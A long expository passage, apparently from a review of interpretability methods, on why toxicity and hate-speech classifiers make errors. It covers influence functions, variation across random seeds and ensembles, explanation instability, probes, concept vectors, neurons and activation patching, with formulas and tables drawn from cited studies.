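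In the original study, the strong penalty cut false positives by more than half and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the group names reduced false positives almost as much but lowered F1 by over four points, because the model could no longer identify who a post was about.

The replication produced mixed results. The weak penalty reduced false positives by four percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs, and Purohit and colleagues report no result for the strong penalty on Gab. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues had reduced false positives from 7.7% to 4.6%, but in the replication they rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%. Purohit and colleagues nevertheless list the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced. The penalty on simple occlusion replicated best. In both studies, it reduced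 false positives on the Gab models to about 10% but lowered F1 by almost four points.

This repair is the strongest case for using imperfect explanations. Simple occlusion has all the weaknesses of methods that delete words, and nobody showed that its scores were faithful for any particular post. This didn't matter, because the researchers judged the repair by the new model's errors rather than by how its explanations looked. But the explanations alone did not reveal the problem, since Kennedy and colleagues took the 25 names from the highest weights of a linear model. A word list would also do little to fix errors on dialect, which involves grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary.

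*Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) used the same explanation method on a multilingual BERT that did badly on English tweets about immigrants. The explanation of one error pointed to hashtags such as #StopTheInvasion, which the dataset's creators had used to collect tweets. When Nozza removed the hashtags from the training data and retrained the model, the F1 score, averaged over both classes, rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The hashtags were therefore part of the cause, but most of the errors must have had other causes.

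### Influence functions

Influence functions start from a single prediction and rank the training examples by how much each one contributed to it. Unlike word counts and word penalties, they don't require someone to suspect a word first. Measuring a contribution exactly requires removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that doing this for every example is usually infeasible, so influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

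Let $L(z)$ be the loss on training example $z$, and let $L(z_t)$ be the loss on the flagged post, with the model's own prediction as the label. The estimate has four steps:

1. At the end of training, the weights minimise the average loss, so the gradients of all the training examples cancel out.
2. Giving $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\nabla L(z)$ and upsets this balance.
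3. The weights have to move until the gradients cancel again. How far depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The required shift is $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.
4. Multiplying the shift by the gradient for the flagged post gives the change in that post's loss.

Per unit of extra weight, the influence of $z$ on the flagged post is therefore

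$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_t)=-\nabla L(z_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so it changes the loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. If the loss goes up, the model has become less confident in its prediction, so the example had supported that prediction.

The simplest model one can train is a single number, the average, which minimises the squared distance to the data. If ten numbers average 5 and one of them is 14, steps 1 to 3 predict that removing the 14 lowers the average by 0.9, to 4.1. The true new average is 4.0.

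BERT has 110 million weights, so the Hessian $H$ has about 12 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Programs instead approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient through repeated small calculations, but this is still slow. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov fine-tuned only the last four layers of BERT and used only 10,000 training examples, yet scoring those examples for one test text took about ten minutes on a graphics processor.

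Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian. It uses copies of the model saved during training and adds up, over these copies, how well the gradients of the two texts align:

$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla L(z_t;\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the weights of copy $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the size of the training step at that point. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on $z$ also lowered the loss on the flagged post. This describes what happened during training but does not estimate what the model would have been like without $z$.

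A newer approach trains a small model to imitate the rankings. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) did this for large language models in *Influcoder* and tested it on filtering out training data that leads to toxic answers. Their encoder scored examples 35 times faster than gradient-based influence computed on the large model, with competitive results.

### How accurate the estimates are

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neither is true of a fine-tuned BERT, so Han and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining. For each test text, they removed the 10% of training examples the method ranked as most supportive of the prediction. On film reviews, the model's confidence fell by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 after removing a random 10%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from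 another, it fell by 11.6 points, compared with almost no change after random removal. So the ranking is informative about BERT. But each test removed 1,000 examples at once, so the results are weak evidence about whether the example ranked first mattered more than the one ranked fiftieth.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates for individual training examples with the results of retraining, mostly on image classifiers. For a network with 2,600 weights trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for the test image with the highest loss. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, it was 0.22. The estimates also depended on choices such as weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. In a small network, training without weight decay lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

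With weight decay, the rank correlation was higher for the test image with the highest loss than for a typical one in nine of eleven comparisons. This is encouraging for the study of errors, because the model almost certainly got the highest-loss image wrong. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparisons used only one image of each kind per network.

Part of the disagreement may come from the retraining rather than the estimates. Basu and colleagues briefly continued training on *all* of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, and the loss on one test image still changed by 0.68. A change of that size can hide the effect of removing a single example. They suggested measuring the influence of groups of examples instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined such experiments and questioned how researchers validate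 the estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models also corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

### A mislabelled post and a widespread pattern

How much these methods help with a wrong moderation decision depends on how the model learned the error. Suppose a classifier flags "I'm gay and sick of these trolls", and its training data contain "I'm gay and tired of these trolls" with the label "violating". The two texts produce similar gradients, and the wrong label makes the training example's gradient large, so the example should rank near the top. An engineer can correct the label, fine-tune again and check whether the flag disappears, ideally with several random seeds. A simple search for similar posts might also find the example, but with either method, the engineer has to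 retrain the model to show that the example contributed to the flag.

A single training example can decide a prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. Their method ranks examples by influence and adds up their estimated effects until the total crosses the decision threshold. In one case, a model had classified a favourable film review as negative, and removing one training example reversed the prediction. That example was a negative review which, like the favourable one, mentioned sex and drugs, but the two had little else in common. Its label was correct, so an engineer would have no obvious reason to delete it. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) found that reversing a prediction can take fewer examples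 if they are relabelled rather than removed.

Errors were harder to trace in hate speech. Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a convex model for which influence functions work well, on BERT's vectors for 9,632 texts from Stormfront. The method proposed a set of training examples whose removal would reverse the prediction for 53% of the test texts, and retraining confirmed the reversal for 44%. The sets averaged 239 examples, and a moderator could hardly read that many posts and name the reason for one decision. Several different sets may also reverse the same prediction, which makes it harder to call any of them the cause.

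A single training example can matter very little, as in the Wikipedia data. The percentages given by Dixon and colleagues imply that about 640 training comments contained "gay" and about 370 of these were toxic. In a model that uses only the presence of the word, removing one toxic comment lowers the log odds for "gay" by about 0.003. To bring the toxicity rate of comments containing "gay" down to the general rate, an engineer would have to delete about 340 of the toxic comments or add about 3,200 harmless ones. An influence ranking would still put some comment first, and an auditor could easily mistake that comment for the cause. Standard influence functions also tend to return outliers and mislabelled examples, which would make the top-ranked comments look even more like an explanation.

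For such patterns, it makes more sense to look at what the influential examples have in common. Han and colleagues found that the most influential examples for their sentence task tended to be pairs that shared many words, which suggested that the model was relying on word overlap. They warn that finding such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on a behaviour, which researchers can measure over many test texts at once. An auditor could use such a definition to look for training posts that generally raise the scores of harmless posts about gay people, then test the result by changing those training posts and retraining.

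A ranking of training examples cannot include examples that are missing from the training data. Nozza trained a multilingual BERT on English and Spanish tweets and tested it on Italian ones. The test set had 276 non-misogynous tweets with a vulgar exclamation that contains an insult to women, and the model misclassified all of them. An influence function would have returned English and Spanish tweets, perhaps with similar insults and correct labels. The model lacked Italian data, and adding 1% of the Italian training set, about 25 tweets, raised the average F1 score from 0.44 to 0.66.

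## Errors that depend on the random seed

Retraining a classifier with a different random seed can produce a model that is about equally accurate but decides differently about a particular post. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. An engineer who corrects a training label, retrains the classifier with a new seed and sees a false flag disappear will probably conclude that the old label caused the error, even though the flag might have disappeared without the correction.

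### Measuring how often models conflict

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured predictive multiplicity in toxicity classifiers. They began with a reference model $h_{\text{ref}}$ and looked for others that did about as well. Researchers call the set of such models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

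$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{h:\ \mathrm{Err}(h)\le(1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{Err}(h_{\text{ref}})\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Err}$ is the share of training texts that a model gets wrong, and $\epsilon$ sets how much worse than the reference a model may be. Nobody can list every model within that limit, so researchers retrain with many seeds and keep the models that meet it.

Arbitrariness is the share of texts on which at least two of the $M$ kept models conflict:

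$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,h(x_i)\neq h'(x_i)\ \text{for some kept } h,h'\,\big]$$

Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that conflict on a text. If $k$ of the $M$ models flag the text, it is

$$PD(x)=\frac{2k(M-k)}{M(M-1)}$$

If 5 of 35 models flag a post, 25% of the pairs of models disagree. If only one model flags it, 6% do. Either way, the post counts fully towards arbitrariness. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) instead uses the chance that two randomly chosen models agree, which it calls self-consistency.

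### Sixty toxicity classifiers

Gomez and colleagues chose their reference models from the most downloaded toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The most accurate was a RoBERTa model trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements whose toxicity is mostly implicit. They fine-tuned its base model 40 times on 4,601 ToxiGen statements, changing only the seed, and kept 35 of the results. They also fine-tuned a smaller RoBERTa 20 times on 100,000 comments from Jigsaw's public datasets and kept 16. Then they tested both groups on four datasets:

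| Test texts | ToxiGen models: arbitrariness | ToxiGen models: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw models: arbitrariness | Jigsaw models: pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

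The two overall figures for the ToxiGen models show how the models typically split on a contested text. Pairs can only conflict on contested texts, so an average of 8.3 ÷ 34.2, or 24%, of the pairs conflict on those texts. If a share $p$ of the models is in the minority, then $2p(1-p)\approx 0.24$, which gives $p\approx 0.14$, or roughly 5 models against 30. A mixture of nearly unanimous and nearly even splits would produce the same 24% average.

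Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who flip a coin in 34% of their cases, but the typical split is 14% to 86%, so the coin is heavily weighted. The 34% also depends on how many models they trained. An additional model can create a conflict but can't remove one, so arbitrariness can only stay the same or rise. With two models, it equals pairwise disagreement, which averages 8.3% here. Suppose each new seed has a 2% chance of producing a model that flags a certain post. The chance that the models conflict on that post is then 4% with two models, 28% with 16, 51% with 35 and 87% with 100.

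Part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may therefore come from comparing 35 models with 16. Pairwise disagreement doesn't grow with the number of models, so it is better for comparing classifiers. When the researchers included all 40 ToxiGen models, arbitrariness on Social Bias Frames rose from 34.4% to 35.9%, while pairwise disagreement stayed at 8.7%. They attribute such increases to the less accurate models they had added, but the larger number of models would tend to raise arbitrariness on its own.

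The test texts were also unusually hard. People wrote many of the DynaHate texts to fool classifiers, and the reference model was only 58% accurate on them. A platform would train on its own users' posts, so it should see fewer conflicts. On a set of Wikipedia comments that overlapped with the Jigsaw training data, all 20 Jigsaw models together conflicted on 4.7% of texts, compared with 26.5% for the 40 ToxiGen models. The Jigsaw rate would probably be higher on new posts, because models tend to agree on texts they were trained on.

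How much the seed changes a model's answers also depends on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on 13 language tasks. Models trained with two different seeds gave the same answer for 98% of sentences from film reviews, but for only 72% of the items in one test of whether a sentence follows from another. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, found that higher-capacity models conflicted less if the extra capacity also made them more accurate.

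### Which posts are affected

The conflict rate varied with the type of text. The ToxiGen models conflicted on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones. The gap was larger for the Jigsaw models, which conflicted on racist texts more than twice as often as on misogynist or misandrist ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues give 38% for texts about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist texts, which is slightly less than double, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

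They regard any such gap as discrimination. However, these groups are the people the texts are about, not necessarily the people who wrote them, so the figures suggest unequal protection from abuse more directly than unequal freedom to speak. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) found a related problem in toxicity classifiers. When only the seed changed, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on toxic and on acceptable texts) stayed fairly stable, but fairness between groups varied widely. A fairness audit of one model may therefore no longer hold after the platform retrains it on the same data.

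Gomez and colleagues found in two datasets that the models conflicted more often on texts that had divided the annotators, but that they also conflicted on many texts that the annotators had labelled unanimously. Some texts in one dataset had a single annotator, so unanimity means little for them. In the other dataset, the Wikipedia comments, at least eight people had judged each text.

### Why errors depend on the seed more than correct decisions

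When two models disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them matches the label. On average, half of their disagreements are therefore errors that the first model makes and the second doesn't. Such errors occur on 3.4% of the ToxiGen test texts. The models misclassified 15% of the test texts on average, so another seed would have corrected about 23% of a model's errors and reversed only about 4% of its correct decisions.

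By the same calculation, the results of Zhou and colleagues imply that retraining with another seed would correct about 22% of the errors on film reviews and 46% of those on the harder inference task. The retrained model would also make new errors on other examples, so the total would not fall by this much.

Suppose 35 models are trained on the same posts with different random seeds. Five of them flag "I'm gay and sick of these trolls", and the platform happens to use one of the five. An importance method may correctly find that "gay" raised this model's score. But the other 30 models let the comment through. The word explains how this model reached its decision, but it only partly explains why the platform removed the comment, because the removal also depended on which seed the platform's model was trained with.

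Gomez and colleagues point out that the deployed model alone cannot show whether an error depends on the random seed, because multiplicity only appears when models are compared. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, cite evidence that a model's confidence may not show whether models with other starting weights would agree, so a score just above the threshold may not be a reliable warning. An outside auditor who can only submit posts to the platform's classifier would need the platform to train more models.

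Retraining with a few different seeds would also help an engineer choose a remedy. If the false flag appears with every seed, the cause is probably in the training data, the labels or the pretrained encoder. If it appears with only a few, retraining once without a suspect training example shows very little about whether that example caused the error.

### Explanations also change with the seed

Models that make the same decision can have different explanations. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. They selected 100 models whose accuracies, between 95.0% and 95.7%, did not differ significantly. They scored each token's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output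 score and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer until it reaches the tokens.

All the models classified the test passages the same way, but their importance scores had a correlation of only 0.13 on one passage and 0.38 on another. In one news article, two models gave the most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. A third gave it to the words for "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader would conclude from the first two explanations that the classifier responds to style, but from the third that it responds to the topic.

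When models trained with different seeds get different explanations, either the models work differently or the explanation method is unreliable. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tried the same method on an easy task in which one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other "James". The scores were almost identical across 100 models and singled out the name, so the method does not produce unstable scores on every task.

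The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but in that class the average correlation between one model's scores and the mean of the other models' scores fell to about 0.7. Abusive comments that a classifier misses may also contain no word that explains the classification, though the experiment didn't include moderation data.

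Other tests found more stability. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both with two different initializations of the classification head. For texts that both models classified alike, they compared the quarter of tokens ranked most important for each model. The overlap, measured as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged 0.68 for plain gradients, 0.65 for SHAP and 0.56 for Integrated Gradients. An overlap of 0.56 means that the lists shared about 72% of their tokens.

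But for gradients, the overlap was just as high, at 0.69, between a trained model and a copy with random weights in its head. For SHAP it fell to 0.29. Some overlap was expected because the copy kept the trained encoder, but the stability of gradients is weak evidence that they reflect the model's decision. The choice of unit also matters. When *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score whole sentences instead of tokens in long film reviews, two BERT models had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases.

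Black and colleagues proved that a model's decisions place almost no limit on its gradients. They start with any two-class model and an unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and piecewise smooth. In each region where the model gives one label, they add a constant to $g$ so that its sign matches the label. This produces a second model that makes the same decisions but, except near the boundary between classes, has the gradients of $g$. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, but the differences can also be large in practice. Models trained to predict credit risk shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

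Bogaert and colleagues want researchers to report the whole distribution of explanations across equally good models. That would show an engineer what the training procedure tends to produce, but a user whose post was removed needs an explanation of the model that removed it, even if the explanations of most other models would differ. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) warn against using an explanation of one model for another, however similar their performance. A platform that retrains its classifier before an appeal should therefore keep the old model.

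### Voting and abstaining

One remedy is to train several models and take a majority vote. Black and colleagues proposed a selective ensemble, which returns the majority label only if a statistical test shows that the majority is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. At the usual 5% significance level, ten models must split at least 9 to 1 for the ensemble to return a label, and twenty must split at least 15 to 5. An ensemble of five always abstains, because five fair coin flips would all agree 6.25% of the time.

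The method guarantees at most a 5% chance, for any input, of returning a label other than the one most seeds would give. On seven datasets of tables and images, no two ensembles of ten or more models returned opposite labels. Ensembles of twenty abstained on 1% to 4% of cases in six of the datasets and on 17% in the smallest. If 14% of models would give a post one label and 86% the other, an ensemble of ten would abstain about 42% of the time, and an ensemble of twenty about 5%.

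Voting makes decisions more repeatable, but it removes only the errors that occur with a minority of seeds. If nearly every model in the ensemble learns to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse, the ensemble will flag the trolls comment by a large majority, and an auditor could mistake the agreement for evidence that the flag is correct.

Ensembles help with explanations. When Black and colleagues averaged the gradients of the models in each ensemble, the averages were more similar between ensembles than gradients were between single models. But the average describes the ensemble, and may not describe how any one model in it works.

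Twenty models also need about twenty times the computing power of one, and someone has to judge the cases on which they abstain. If an ensemble abstained on 2% of Roblox's 6.1 billion daily chat messages, 122 million messages a day would still need a decision. It would be more realistic to run the ensemble on appeals, where a split vote would be a good reason for a person to look again.

### Is one fixed model arbitrary?

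A trained model gives the same text the same score every time. A platform that uses one model could therefore reply that all its users are subject to the same rule, and that any rule has borderline cases. It could also fairly object to being compared to a judge who flips coins, since chance affects the model during training and not each time it scores a post. But this consistency lasts only until the model is retrained. Reusing the same seed would make a training run repeatable, but it wouldn't justify choosing that seed.

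Human moderators are inconsistent too, and often more so. A single rater of Civil Comments missed about 40% of the comments that the other raters called toxic. Gomez and colleagues answer that people may disagree because they interpret a rule differently, which cannot explain disagreement between models that differ only in their seed. They also argue that a random decision violates fair procedure even if it is correct. Much human moderation would fail that standard, since the outcome can depend on who reviews the post. A stronger argument against using a single model is that an arbitrary feature of a deployed classifier affects every similar post on the platform, whereas a careless moderator affects one queue.

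A platform that replaces the classifier with a large language model and a written policy no longer chooses a fine-tuning seed, but it still makes other arbitrary choices, such as how to structure the prompt and which model to use. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes "prompt multiplicity", in which a model is about equally accurate on average with differently structured prompts but gives different answers to individual questions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two models applying Bluesky's policy to posts that had been moderated reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For another pair, the correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.87 when they agreed on a decision and 0.48 when they disagreed.

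## Explaining errors from inside the model

The methods described so far relate a decision to the words of the post, the training data or the random seed. Other methods examine the twelve layers of computation between the words and the score. Anyone who has a copy of the classifier can record every number in these layers. Some methods use the recordings only to check whether a certain piece of information is present, while the most ambitious try to split everything the model represents into readable parts. An auditor who can only submit posts to a platform's classifier cannot make these recordings, and so cannot use any of the methods that need them.

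### Information that the classifier may ignore

A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's internal vectors as input. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether BERT can distinguish complaints about abuse from abuse itself. The engineer collects a few hundred examples of each, records the CLS vector of every text at some layer, and fits a logistic regression to separate the two groups. If this probe also works on new texts, the vectors contain information that distinguishes complaints from abuse.

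The classifier may still ignore that information. Imagine a CLS vector with only two numbers, $h_1$ for hostile vocabulary and $h_2$ for complaining, and a classification head that computes

$$F=1.2\,h_1+0\cdot h_2$$

A probe can identify every complaint from $h_2$, but $h_2$ has no effect on the decision. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about internal features in general: a useful predictor may not be a variable that the model uses.

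A probe's accuracy is measured over a whole set of texts, so it is better evidence about a class of errors than about a single error. The probe's result on one text can still narrow down the cause of an error. If the probe recognises "I'm gay and sick of these trolls" as a complaint and the classifier flags it anyway, the information reached the probed layer, but the later steps did not use it or gave more weight to something else. If the probe fails too, the information may be missing from that layer or present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

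### Sensitivity to a named concept

Concept activation vectors add a test of whether the output responds to the information. Researchers first developed the method for image models. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) applies it to RoBERTa classifiers for abusive language:

1. Collect texts that express a concept, along with random texts.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the internal vectors of the two groups. The concept vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them.
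3. Repeat this with different samples of the texts, because each sample gives a slightly different vector.
4. Measure how fast the score $F$ changes when the vector $h$ of a text moves slightly in the direction of the concept:

$$S=\nabla_h F(h)\cdot v$$

In the example with two numbers, the concept vector for complaints is $(0,1)$ and the gradient is $(1.2,0)$. $S$ is therefore zero, which means the classifier doesn't use complaints even though it represents them.

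*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi et al., 2022) used the method to study how well a RoBERTa classifier copes with a new kind of abuse, the anti-Asian racism that came with Covid-19. An ordinary test would have needed separate sets of explicit and implicit abuse, which are expensive to label, but concept vectors needed only a few hand-picked examples of each. A classifier that is sensitive to the explicit examples but not to the implicit ones will probably catch new slurs but miss new insinuations.

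This method suits false negatives better than word-importance scores do, because it can detect that an effect is absent. An engineer could build a vector for "complaining about abuse" and check whether it lowers the score, as it should. The calculation gives a value of $S$ for every post, but researchers normally summarise these values over many posts to draw conclusions about the concept.

But the engineer has to think of the concept first, and the vector also reflects anything else the examples have in common. If most of the sample complaints contain the word "sick", the vector partly represents that word. The sensitivity is also a slope, so, like a gradient, it describes only the effect of tiny changes.

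### What a single neuron means

Researchers can also pick a neuron and look for whatever activates it, without choosing a concept in advance. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the meaning a neuron appears to have can depend on the dataset. They ran a large set of sentences through BERT and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset, but its top sentences followed different patterns on others. They found the same effect for combinations of neurons.

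According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the researchers used four datasets and annotated the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. They proposed three causes: each dataset has its own peculiarities, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Because of the third, the sentences at the extreme end of any direction tend to resemble each other, whatever that direction does in the model. A neuron that activates most strongly on slurs in a research dataset full of abuse might activate most strongly on football results in ordinary chat.

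Results like this one turned many researchers away from neurons. The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations.

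Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron's output explains the pairing, since it adds the token "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

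None of this overturns the result on BERT. The newer studies examine language models that write text, and Cammarata's essay also covers image models, but none of the models is an encoder fine-tuned to sort posts. The term "neuron" also refers to something different in the newer studies. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the 768-number vectors that come out of BERT's final layer, while the newer studies look at the hidden units of the feed-forward steps (BERT-base has 3,072 such units in each layer). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies hidden units that multiply two values together, whereas each of BERT's passes a single value through a curve.

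Even if BERT's units were just as clean, there would be many to read. Tigges and colleagues found that a model with 35 billion parameters hardly got worse when they kept only the most active 8% of its feed-forward units for each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the same test on 23 open models and found that smaller models need a larger share. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its units, and the smallest, with 270 million parameters, 37.9%. At that rate, BERT-base would need about 14,000 of its 36,864 units for every token of a post. The decision to flag the post may depend on far fewer units, but someone would first have to identify them.

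Neurons may be more useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pre-training, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If BERT behaves in the same way, part of a moderation classifier's reaction to "gay" may come from associations learned in pre-training, and comparing the two models could show this.

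### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching tests whether a component caused a decision, which is a separate question from what the component represents. An engineer runs the classifier on "I'm gay and sick of these trolls" and on the same comment with "gay" masked, and records every attention head's output both times. The engineer then repeats the masked run, but replaces one head's output with the recording from the original comment. If the score rises most of the way to its original value, that head carried much of the information from "gay". Researchers use the term "circuit" for a group of components that together reproduce a behaviour.

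Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, looked for circuits in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect biased sentences in American news articles. In each biased sentence, experts had marked the words responsible for the bias, on average fewer than two tokens. Chen and colleagues masked these words, patched every attention head in turn and ranked the heads by how much they changed the average probability of bias. They then tested the top heads together, up to 30 at a time.

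They measured success by a gap, the average probability of bias for biased sentences minus the average for unbiased ones. $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ is the gap for the intact model. $\Delta_{\text{only}}$ is the gap when the masked words stay masked and only the chosen heads get their original outputs back. $\Delta_{\text{without}}$ is the gap when the words are visible and the chosen heads get the outputs from the masked text. The two measures are

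$$\text{retention}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{only}}}{|\Delta_{\text{full}}|},\qquad \text{rescue}=\Delta_{\text{only}}-\Delta_{\text{without}}$$

Retention is the share of the gap that the chosen heads restore. Rescue is positive if they restore more of the gap than remains without them.

Chen and colleagues trained each model in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, and the other added a penalty that pushed the model's attention towards the words the experts had marked. They measured plausibility as the chance that a marked token has a higher importance score than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results with 30 heads and, for each model, the most plausible of three attention-based importance methods:

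| Model | Training | Plausibility | Full gap | Gap with 30 heads | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.306 | 0.173 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| BERT-base | Attention penalty | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.068 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.92 | −0.00 |
| BERT-large | Attention penalty | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
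| RoBERTa-base | Attention penalty | 0.67 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa-large | Attention penalty | 0.66 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

In the ordinary BERT-base model, one head restored 18% of the gap, ten heads restored 29%, and 30 of the 144 heads restored 57%, so no small group of heads was responsible for the decisions. In RoBERTa-large, 30 heads restored almost nothing. However, 30 heads are only 8% of the 384 in each large model, compared with 21% in the base models, which biases the comparison against the large models.

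The highest retention in the table, 0.92 for BERT-large, means very little because it is a share of a gap of only 0.016, and the rescue score is just below zero. That gap is suspiciously small, given that this model classified sentences about as well as the others, with an F1 score of 0.81. The discrepancy probably arises because Chen and colleagues measured all the gaps with a separate probe trained on the final CLS vectors, rather than with the models' own classification heads. If the probe hardly separates biased from unbiased sentences while the model does so quite well, a circuit that explains the probe's output may not explain the model's decisions.

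More plausible importance scores were not reliably more faithful in these results, if retention is a fair measure of faithfulness. RoBERTa-base with ordinary training had the most plausible scores but restored only 29% of its gap, about half as much as BERT-base, whose scores were much less plausible. The attention penalty raised retention and slightly lowered plausibility in RoBERTa-base, but did the reverse in RoBERTa-large. Across all eight models, the correlation between plausibility and retention is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither measure can substitute for the other.

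Their circuits describe a model's average behaviour over many sentences, including those it gets right and those it gets wrong, so they don't explain any particular error. Patching can in principle explain a single error, as the example with the trolls comment shows, but the result would be a list of heads. An engineer could use the list to check whether the same heads cause other false flags, but a moderator or the writer of the comment couldn't use it.

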